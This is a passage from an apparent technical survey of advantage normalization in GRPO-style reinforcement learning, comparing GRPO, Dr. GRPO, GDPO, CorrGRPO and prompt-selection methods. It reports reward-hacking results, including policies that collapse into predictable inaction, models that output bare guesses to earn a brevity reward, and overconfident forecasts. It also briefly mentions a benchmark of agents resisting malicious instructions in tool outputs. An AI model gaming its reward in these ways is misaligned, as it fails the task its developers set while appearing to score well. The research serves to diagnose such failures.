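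Liu and colleagues called GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a difficulty bias, while *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calls it a modeling choice. Dividing by the standard deviation is a flaw if the goal is the average success rate on the training prompts, because it optimizes something else, but the extra weight on hard prompts is useful if they matter more than their share of that average.

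The weight on nearly solved prompts is harder to justify, though it can help when errors compound. An agent that must complete ten steps in a row finishes 60% of the time if each step has a 95% chance of success, and 90% of the time if each has a 99% chance. A developer who wants to favour only the hard prompts can use one of the last three rows of the table instead of GRPO's divisor.

Group size limits the effect in practice. A mixed group of eight has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it multiplies the group's advantages by between 2 and 3. The largest multiplier is 1.51 times the smallest. This ratio rises to 2.1 for groups of 16 and 4.0 for groups of 64. Small groups therefore never get the very large weights that the arcsine formula gives near 0% and 100%.

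*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 problems from the Big-Math dataset. Without division, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update. With division and very large groups, they would receive 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, division raised their share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

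The simulation trained a separate policy, consisting of a single number, for each of 6,000 prompts over 150 steps. The hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with division by the standard deviation, σ, and 88% without it. Part of that gap may come from larger steps, since σ never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update at a given learning rate. Because each prompt had its own policy, the simulation can't show whether extra weight on hard prompts slows learning on the others.

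### Whether division cures low reward variance

Dividing by the standard deviation fully corrects one kind of low variance, in which all the reward gaps on a prompt shrink by the same factor. The standard deviation shrinks by that factor too, so the advantages stay the same. For example, rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 give the same GRPO advantages as rewards of 1, 0 and 0. So GRPO would largely undo the compression in the Pythia experiment, where the reward was 1,000 times too small on half of the prompts.

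Two implementation details can weaken this repair. Code usually adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 shrinks the advantages by 17% when the standard deviation is 0.0005 and by two-thirds when it is 0.00005. Rounding can also erase small gaps between rewards before the division. In bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are 0.031 apart, so a reward model that outputs scores in this format turns many smaller gaps into ties.

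Division can't create a signal in a zero-variance group, where every advantage is already zero, and it doesn't make such groups any rarer.

A more serious problem arises when the gaps between the outputs' true scores are smaller than the errors in the scores. Suppose the reward model's scoring noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the outputs' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 on another.

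| True spread | Typical advantage without division | Typical advantage with division | Share of advantage variance that reflects true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 4% |

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the second prompt's advantages, which are almost entirely noise, as large as the first prompt's. Without division, the second prompt has little influence on the update. Low reward variance can mean that a reward model has compressed real differences or that there are hardly any differences to learn, and division has the same effect in both cases.

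The repeated scoring described earlier helps distinguish them, though it can't reveal errors that the reward model makes consistently. If the noise is random and has a standard deviation of 0.05, adding 0.05 to the divisor halves the second prompt's advantages and reduces the first prompt's by only 9%.

Fractional rewards can cause a similar problem even when the scores are correct. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend titles for Reddit requests, which several people had often answered. One of their rewards was the fraction of those people who had named the recommended title. Suppose 40 people answered, and one output in a group of eight names a title that only one person suggested, while the other outputs earn nothing. That output's advantage is 0.022 without dividing by the standard deviation. With the division,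 it is 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the title.

In one run with Llama-3.2-3B, using this reward and dividing by the standard deviation made training diverge. The KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. When Li and colleagues added controls on list length, Qwen3.5-2B trained normally with the same reward, so the amplification doesn't always make training diverge. Their final method gives a title a reward of 1 if anyone named it and 0 otherwise, which keeps the divisor within the narrow range for pass-or-fail rewards.

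### Where to subtract the KL penalty

With group normalization, the strength of the KL penalty depends on when the developer applies it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation rescales a penalty that is already part of the reward, but not one added to the loss afterwards.

If the penalty is added after the division by σ, dividing a prompt's reward gradient by σ shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as multiplying the penalty coefficient λ by σ. For pass-or-fail rewards, the effective coefficient is 0.5λ at a success rate of 50% and about 0.1λ at 1%. The policy is therefore freer to move away from the reference model on very hard and very easy prompts.

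The difference is extreme for compressed rewards. Without division, the earlier rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50 with λ = 0.05 raise A's probability only to 0.55. If division comes before the penalty, the arcsine objective pulls towards A more strongly than the penalty pulls back at every value of A's probability, so that probability climbs towards 1. If the penalty is inside the reward, the policy can still settle at 0.55, because at that point all three outputs have the same penalized reward and every advantage is zero.

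If a policy moves much further than expected after a switch to GRPO, it may therefore need a larger λ. This matters most when the raw rewards differed only slightly because the outputs were almost equally good.

### Overconfident predictions of random outcomes

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also change the direction of learning within a prompt. This happens when the standard deviation depends on chance events outside the policy's control, such as the result of a scientific experiment.

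Suppose the policy predicts the probability that an experiment succeeds, and the true probability is 0.7. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the policy assigned to the actual result. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that predicting the true probability gives the highest expected reward. In the next table, half of the group predicts 0.7 and the other half 0.9. The middle columns show the reward for predicting 0.9 minus the reward for predicting 0.7, and the last column shows the same difference in advantages after dividing by the standard deviation.

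| Result | Chance | Difference in reward | Difference in advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.7 | +0.25 | +2 |
| Failure | 0.3 | −1.10 | −2 |
| Average | – | −0.15 | +0.8 |

Without division, the rare but large loss after a failure outweighs the frequent small gain after a success, so the policy moves towards 0.7. Division makes the loss and the gain the same size, and the gain happens more often, so the policy moves towards 0.9. The same calculation then favours 0.99 over 0.9.

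Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in two experiments. The first used synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a positive answer, and a minimal policy that chose a prediction between 0.01 and 0.99. With GRPO, the policy learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below 0.5. The second trained Qwen3-4B, with four outputs per prompt, to predict whether altering a gene with CRISPR would have a strong effect on cells.

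Calibration error in the next table is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency, with predictions sorted into ten bins.

| Method | Calibration error, synthetic data | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

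Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 0.5, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone would miss the problem. The CRISPR comparison probably overstates how large the problem would be with early stopping. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated a late checkpoint to see which predictions GRPO converged to.

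Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score, another proper scoring rule that penalizes the squared error of the prediction, so the cause is not specific to logarithms. When most predictions are above 0.5, rewards vary more after a failure than after a success, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

### Penalties that lose their size

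Some developers use the size of a penalty to control how cautious the policy is. In training with *explicit confidence targets*, the prompt states a target accuracy t, and the policy either answers or declines to answer. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the policy's chance of being right is q, answering has an expected reward of (q − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when q exceeds t. The same policy should then decline more often when the prompt states a higher target.

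Group normalization removes most of the difference between targets. The next table shows a group in which half the outputs are wrong and half decline to answer.

| Target accuracy | Reward for a wrong answer | Its advantage without division | Its advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 90% | −9 | −4.5 | −1 |

When a group has only two different rewards, the advantages after division depend only on how many outputs earned each reward, so the size of the penalty affects them only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. They argue that this explains why an earlier attempt with GRPO failed to make a model respond to its confidence target.

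Their method, RLEC, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With Qwen3-4B-Base, raising the accuracy target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the policy declined from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. When He and colleagues restored the division, the policy declined about equally often at every target.

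Leaving out division also exposes the policy to very large penalties. At a target of 99%, a wrong answer would lose 99 points, and a few such prompts could dominate the batch. RLEC therefore multiplies all rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b. The best decision at each target stays the same because all rewards on a prompt share the same positive factor.

The choice of b still mattered a great deal, because prompts with different targets share the same parameters. With b = 0, the policy learned to distinguish the targets early, but the rate at which it declined fluctuated sharply. With b = 1, it failed to distinguish them. RLEC raises b from 0 to 1 during training, so the influence of high targets starts strong and then weakens.

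### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some developers reward outputs for differing from the others in their group, to keep the policy from giving everyone the same answer. The group-mean baseline then changes the objective, even without dividing by the standard deviation, because the other outputs' rewards depend on the output being scored.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean gives an output credit for lowering the other outputs' rewards. In a group of two, both outputs get the same bonus for being different, so subtracting the mean cancels it. The advantages are therefore zero whether the outputs are two different good answers or two copies of one good answer.

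Their alternative, Team-GRPO, gives each output credit for its effect on the reward of the whole group. They tested it by training Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, rewarding it for matching the real distribution of answers. The table shows the squared difference between the model's distribution and the human one on unseen questions, so lower is better.

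| Method | 2 outputs per question | 4 outputs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| GRPO without division | 0.491 | 0.181 |
| GRPO | 0.508 | 0.207 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 |

With two outputs per question, both versions of GRPO learned to give the majority's answer almost every time. Subtracting the group mean caused most of the problem, and dividing by the standard deviation made the results only slightly worse.

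Dividing by the standard deviation had a larger effect in a simpler test. The policy chose among four options with quality scores of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each output also earned a bonus equal to the fraction of the other outputs in its group that had a different option. The group's reward is highest when the policy chooses the best option with a probability of 54%.

| Outputs per group | Probability of the best option, no division (theory) | With division (theory) | With division (trained model) |
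|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| 6 | 81.3% | 81.4% | – |
| 8 | 79.2% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

Dividing by the standard deviation moved the end point closer to the optimum for groups of four and eight but made almost no difference for groups of six. The trained model closely matched the theory, so the effect was real, but there is no simple rule for predicting it. Changing the group size to save compute could therefore change the policy's final behavior.

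### Comparing group, batch and no division

*Batch-level normalization* divides all the advantages in a training batch by one shared standard deviation. This preserves their relative sizes, so a penalty of 9 remains nine times as large as a penalty of 1. It also keeps the scale of the updates fairly steady as the policy improves, which makes the KL coefficient easier to set. However, one extreme reward can still shrink every other advantage in its batch. According to Li and colleagues, REINFORCE++ (another method without a critic) and Mistral's Magistral both use it.

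For ordinary rewards, controlled comparisons show small and inconsistent differences between dividing by the standard deviation and not dividing. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, while GRPO reached 52.6% in one run. The gap is about as large as the difference between the two seeds, and Dr. GRPO's change to the length adjustment could also have contributed to it.

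*SeeUPO* (2026) compared all three options on agent tasks from AppWorld and BFCL v4, which test the use of apps and software tools. Batch-level normalization gave the best overall results, slightly ahead of group normalization. Its average success rate was 60.8%, compared with 60.3% for group normalization. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeded was 72.9% with batch-level normalization and 70.1% with group normalization.

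The recommendation experiments give the broadest comparison of group and batch scaling. With a reward based on one person's suggestions, group scaling did better in six of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and batch scaling did better in four. Nine of the ten gaps were smaller than 0.6 percentage points. With the reward that pools everyone's suggestions, group scaling did better by 0.7 points for a 2-billion-parameter model, but Li and colleagues found no clear difference for larger models.

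These results suggest that the choice should depend on the form of the reward. With a reliable pass-or-fail check, all three options are reasonable, and the choice depends mainly on how much weight hard prompts should have. Group normalization is also useful with a reward model if the spread of its scores varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality and the gaps between scores are well above the scoring noise.

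Group normalization is a poor choice when the size of a reward carries information, as in probability forecasts and graded penalties. Batch-level normalization preserves that information and keeps the scale steady. Skipping the division is simpler and works well if the rewards already have a sensible limit. Wei and colleagues mainly used advantages that were not divided by the standard deviation for their robot and pendulum control tasks, where rewards were continuous and standard deviations could vary by orders of magnitude between groups.

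## Combining several rewards into one signal

Developers often want answers that are correct, follow a format and stay short, and they may also reward an agent for individual steps. They usually combine these rewards by multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. A reward's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies among the outputs for one prompt.

### Nominal and effective weights

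A format reward that every output earns has no influence, whatever its weight, because subtracting the group mean removes it. In general, a reward's share of the variance in a group's advantages is

w · Cov(r, R) / Var(R)

where w is its nominal weight, r is the reward and R is the weighted total. The shares add up to 1. A share is negative if the reward tends to be low where the total is high.

The next table gives an example with three uncorrelated rewards.

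| Reward | Nominal weight | Standard deviation in the group | Weight × standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 41% |
| Reward model score | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 59% |
| Format | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The correctness reward has five times the weight of the reward model's score but less influence on the update. Each reward's share of that influence also changes from prompt to prompt. If every output fails the correctness check, the reward model's share rises to 100%.

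*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that high-variance rewards dominate a sum of rewards. It calls GDPO, the method described next, essential when rewards differ greatly in scale or variance.

### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how GRPO loses information when it normalizes the sum of several rewards. Suppose a group has two outputs, each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one output earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the better output earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same.

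GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization) changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the batch mean from these sums and divide by the batch standard deviation.

After the second step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of ±0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41. The third step stops the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

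GDPO's first two steps compute a weighted sum in which each reward's weight is w/σ, where σ is that reward's standard deviation in the group. Suppose only the first of four outputs earns reward A, and only the second and third earn reward B. The first three outputs have equal totals, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.63 and the next two 0.37, because reward A is rarer and so has a smaller standard deviation.

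GDPO can't separate some ties. If three outputs earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the two normalized rewards are exact negatives of each other, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues suggest, incorrectly, that GDPO would give these outputs non-zero advantages.

Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. The table shows averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

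| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

They attribute the 0% to unstable training. The difference in scale may also have contributed, since without division a format error lowers the reward by 1 point, while correctness can change it by up to 6. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format.

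They also trained three models on mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows results on AIME problems.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
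| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but every model lost accuracy during training. Before training, 71% to 92% of answers exceeded the limit. On easier benchmarks, the two methods' accuracy often differed by no more than a point for the two larger models.

When DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained on coding tasks with one reward for the fraction of tests passed and another for length, GDPO achieved pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO on four benchmarks. With a third reward for running without errors, the two methods had about the same pass rates, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and exceeded the length limit less often.

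Separate normalization can also help with continuous rewards. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) used it to train image-captioning models on precision, coverage and writing quality, and reported that it outperformed GRPO. In text-to-image training, *Multi-GRPO* (2025) tested a larger fixed weight as an alternative. Raising the weight of an image-preference score from 1 to 4, 7 and 10 improved that score but lowered the rewards for correct text and colour. Normalizing the three rewards separately gave a better balance, probably because it adjusts the weights for every group.

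### How a tiny reward gets full weight

Dividing by the standard deviation becomes dangerous when every output in a group fails the main task. If C is the reward that all the outputs share and s is an auxiliary reward with a small weight λ, each output's total is C + λs. The mean is C + λs̄ and the standard deviation is λσ_s, so the advantage is

λ(s − s̄) / (λσ_s) = (s − s̄) / σ_s

The weight λ cancels, so an auxiliary reward with a weight of 0.001 has the same effect on this group as one with a weight of 1.

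Some developers want groups of responses with equal accuracy to produce an update. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a diversity reward partly because these groups would otherwise produce none. But a developer who adds a small reward as a mild preference may not expect it to dominate the update whenever the task is hard.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied this failure in agents based on Qwen3 models. The main environment was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, where success earned 10 points and failure earned 0. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as location, and received an auxiliary reward of λ times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. These auxiliary rewards add up to at most λ over an episode, which is 1% of the reward for success when λ is 0.1.

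Wang trained the 4-billion-parameter agent with λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, the largest advantages in all-fail groups were between 7 and 9, with no trend as λ increased. Advantages could be this large because the training code normalized up to about 200 individual steps together in each group. All three agents collapsed to a success rate of 1% or less, while agents trained without the prediction reward reached about 40% to 50%. Agents with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed.

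The collapse reinforces itself because, as the agent fails more often, more groups contain only failures, and the prediction reward has more influence on training. The agent then moves towards situations that are easy to predict, where it fails again. One collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for one that hadn't collapsed, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It made almost no invalid moves and predicted its observations perfectly, but it never completed a task. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that avoids surprise wouldn't just stay in a dark room.

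The next table compares several remedies for the 4-billion-parameter agent, each tested on 140 tasks after training.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, task reward only | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 0.7% |
| With the prediction reward, discarding all-fail groups | 40.7% |
| With the prediction reward, normalizing each reward separately | 27.9% |
| With the prediction reward, without division | 52.9% |
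| Task reward only, without division | 57.9% |

Each row comes from one training run, and the uncertainty from the 140 tasks alone is about 8 points either way, so only the largest gaps are reliable. Separate normalization prevented the collapse but did poorly again with a second random seed, scoring 32.1% against 40.7% for the task reward alone. It still scales tiny differences in prediction accuracy up to a fixed size, although Wang limited that size to λ.

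Fading out the prediction reward early in training also prevented the collapse, but fading it out more slowly didn't. When the division was removed 70 steps after an agent had collapsed, the agent didn't recover in the next 50 steps. None of the agents trained on the prediction reward did measurably better than a comparable agent without it, so leaving it out would have been the safest choice in these experiments.

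### Giving the easy reward only after success

Giving the secondary reward a small weight also fails to protect the main task in simpler settings. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens.

| Reward | Pass@4 (any of four attempts correct) | Average length in tokens |
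|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Sum with equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Equal weights, each reward normalized separately | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

With every sum of the rewards, the model learned to write just a guess. When the weights were equal, leaving out the division didn't help because a short wrong answer still earned as much as a long correct one. When the auxiliary reward was for negative numbers as answers, a weight of 0.1 didn't harm the 4-billion-parameter model but made a smaller model give negative answers almost every time.

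The last row uses a *gate*, which gives the auxiliary reward only when the main task succeeds. A short correct answer gets 1, a longer correct answer gets 0.5 and any wrong answer gets 0. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are all 0, so the division has no variance to amplify. The gate lowered pass@4 by about 5 points and shortened the answers by 44%.

Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 for DeepSeek-R1-7B hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Gating the length reward raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's starting accuracy, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

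### When separate normalization overrides the weights

A gate doesn't solve the same problem in groups where every output succeeds. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si et al., 2026) gives an example using GDPO with a gated length reward and eight outputs per group. If all eight answers are correct and one has a length reward 0.01 below the rest, its advantage before the batch step is −2.47. If four answers are correct with full length rewards and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.87. GDPO therefore penalizes the slightly longer answer more than a wrong one, even though correctness and length have equal nominal weights.

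To measure the effect, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. All four tasks had gated length rewards, and writing also had a gated reward model score. Near the end of training, all the answers were correct in 16% of the mathematics groups used for updates. Removing every gated reward raised the average mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3, so it wasn't a good solution.

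CONCUR instead adjusts each gated reward after normalizing it. It makes the smallest change that satisfies two rules:

- An output with a higher main reward can't have a lower auxiliary score.
- Outputs with the maximum main reward must have equal auxiliary scores.

The next table shows average scores on 15 benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.7 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
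| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 55.3 | 53.9 | 59.1 |

GDPO had no consistent advantage over GRPO here, so its earlier gains may depend on the choice of tasks and rewards. CONCUR's second rule also has a drawback. When correctness is pass-or-fail, training under this rule no longer favors short correct answers over long ones, and the length reward of correct mathematics answers fell during training. A developer who wants short answers would need to drop that rule.

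### CorrGRPO's correlation-based denominator

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the number that GRPO divides by. The variance of a total reward is the sum of all entries in its component rewards' covariance matrix, whose diagonal contains each reward's own variance. In the paper's example with three rewards, two are almost perfectly correlated, and the third varies on a much larger scale. The third reward's variance makes up 91% of the sum, so it almost completely determines the divisor.

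CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. For two rewards with correlation ρ, the advantage is

((r₁ − r̄₁) + (r₂ − r̄₂)) / √(2 + 2ρ)

where each reward already includes its weight. If the two rewards are identical, the divisor is 2 and the advantage is r₁ − r̄₁. Counting the same reward twice therefore doesn't double the update.

The numerator is the same as GRPO's, so CorrGRPO changes how much each group counts but not the direction of its update. A reward with a large scale still dominates within the group. But if only one reward varies, as in an all-fail group, the divisor is 1, so a small weight λ on that reward no longer cancels. Hu and colleagues didn't test CorrGRPO on the dark-room problem.

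The formula can produce very large advantages when rewards are exactly opposed. Suppose half of a group earns only a reward worth 1, and the other half only a reward worth 0.5. Each total differs from the mean by 0.25, but ρ is −1, so the divisor would be zero. The published code adds 0.000001 under the square root, which gives a divisor of 0.001 and advantages of ±250. A developer using this method should set a larger minimum for the divisor.

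For code generation, Hu and colleagues combined seven rewards to train four Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. CorrGRPO's average pass rate on four benchmarks was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's and 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than GDPO's. On two tool-calling benchmarks, it scored 1.8 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO on average.

CorrGRPO was also used to train agents to complete users' tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On Agent Security Bench, a combined score for both goals rose from 31.4% with GRPO to 47.9% with CorrGRPO for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for Qwen3-8B. Part of the gain may come from no longer dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward. GRPO without this division resembles CorrGRPO when rewards are only weakly correlated, but the main experiments didn't include it.

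### Checking the effective weights

The most useful check is to log each reward's within-group standard deviation and its share of the advantage, using the formula at the start of this section. For GDPO, the calculation should use the normalized rewards. Average reward curves can't replace these logs. Wang recorded only batch averages, and so couldn't directly measure how much of the spread came from the prediction reward.

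Averaging over all groups can hide an auxiliary reward that dominates only some of them, so it is best to report each reward's share of the signal separately for groups where every output fails, groups with mixed results and groups where every output succeeds. If an auxiliary reward dominates the all-fail groups, the developer can gate that reward or discard those groups. The filter that discards them should check for ties in the main reward, because small auxiliary differences will usually keep the total rewards from being tied.

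If a reward that barely varies has a large influence under GDPO, adding a constant to its standard deviation before dividing can reduce that influence. In the example with the length difference of 0.01, adding 0.1 to each standard deviation shrinks the penalty from −2.47 to −0.08, while a wrong answer in the half-correct group still gets −1.58. The right constant depends on the smallest difference that matters for that reward.

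Developers also need to plot the main reward separately from the total. In the brevity experiment, the total could keep rising while the model stopped solving problems, so a developer watching only the total would have thought the run was succeeding.

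## Choosing prompts that give mixed results

With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy learns from a group only if the group is *mixed*, meaning it contains both successes and failures. Choosing better prompts can make mixed groups more common.

### How often a group has zero variance

If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, all G outputs in a group succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the group has zero variance with probability

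p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 25% or 75% | 32% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

If a pool's success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 22% of groups of eight would have zero reward variance. The share can be much higher in real pools. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts drawn at random from 17,398 mathematics problems, and 54% of the groups had zero variance.

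Larger groups are more likely to give mixed results, but the same number of outputs then covers fewer prompts. Suppose a training step can generate 1,024 outputs and the policy solves each prompt 5% of the time.

| Outputs per group | Prompts per step | Chance that a group is mixed | Mixed groups per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 19% | 47 |
| 8 | 128 | 34% | 43 |
| 16 | 64 | 56% | 36 |
| 64 | 16 | 96% | 15 |

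The benefit of a larger group also depends on whether training divides advantages by the standard deviation. Without the division, the squared advantages in a group add up to (G − 1)p(1 − p) on average, so doubling the group from 8 to 16 outputs raises the average per output by only 7%. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves that, with the division, every mixed group of a given size has the same total. Doubling the group then raises the average per output by 78% for a prompt with a 5% success rate, but by only 8% for one with a 50% success rate. Larger groups therefore mainly help GRPO learn from very hard and very easy prompts.

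*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) compared group sizes when training Qwen2.5-3B to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. With a fixed total of 128 outputs per step, the success rate was 24.2% with 32 prompts and 4 outputs each, but 15.6% with 8 prompts and 16 outputs each.

### Discarding groups and sampling again

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, includes a procedure called *dynamic sampling*:

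1. Sample a group of outputs for each prompt in the batch.
2. Discard every group with zero variance.
3. Sample more groups until the batch has the planned number of mixed ones, or until the number of attempts reaches a cap.

Replacing groups whose outputs all succeed or all fail until every group is mixed guarantees a useful batch, but generating the discarded outputs still takes compute. If the new groups come from the same prompt, a prompt with a 5% success rate needs three groups of eight outputs on average to produce a mixed one, and a prompt with a 1% success rate needs 13.

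Ellison and colleagues resampled each prompt up to four more times. Dynamic sampling generated 1.48 times as many groups per update as ordinary GRPO, but raised average mathematics accuracy only from 37.7% to 38.5% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 48.1% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B.

Sha and colleagues found a larger gain in short runs of 60 steps with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 60.5% with dynamic sampling and 54.5% without it. However, dynamic sampling generated more than twice as many outputs, so part of the gain may come from the extra compute. About 40% of its outputs were in zero-variance groups, and another 13% were in mixed groups that went unused because the last round of sampling overfilled the batch.

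Discarding groups also biases the remaining advantages, as the section on baselines explained.

### Predicting success before sampling

A selector can avoid some of this waste by estimating each prompt's success rate before generating outputs. GRESO uses past rewards to skip prompts that are likely to give zero variance. MoPPS keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's success rate and uses it to choose prompts. Both rely on past outputs from the policy, so they have little data at the start of training.

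ThinkPrior gets its first estimates from a smaller model. Sha and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answer each of 250 problems 16 times. ThinkPrior converts each problem's results into about four imaginary attempts by the policy, so a problem the small model solves half the time starts with two successes and two failures. These counts define a beta distribution over the policy's success rate on that problem. At each step, ThinkPrior selects the prompts it estimates are most likely to give a mixed group, then adds the policy's actual successes and failures to their counts.

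The score depends on how certain the estimate of the prompt's success rate is. With groups of eight, a prompt known to have a 50% success rate has a 99% chance of giving both successes and failures. If the only evidence is two successes and two failures, the expected chance is 89%, because the true rate could be close to 0 or 1.

The table shows averages over three runs.

| Method | Outputs generated per step | Zero-variance groups in the first 10 steps | MATH500 accuracy |
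|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 64 | 37.9% | 54.5% |
| GRESO | 64 | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| MoPPS | 64 | 42.5% | 56.1% |
| ThinkPrior | 64 | 13.8% | 56.1% |
| Dynamic sampling | 138 | 36.2% | 60.5% |
| ThinkPrior with dynamic sampling | 123 | 15.8% | 60.5% |

ThinkPrior is better at saving compute than at raising accuracy. Sha and colleagues also compared it with a version that started from the same uninformative estimate for every prompt, running each version 16 times. Starting from the small model's answers instead cut early zero-variance groups by 55%, but accuracy differed by only 0.7 percentage points (confidence interval −2.2 to 3.5).

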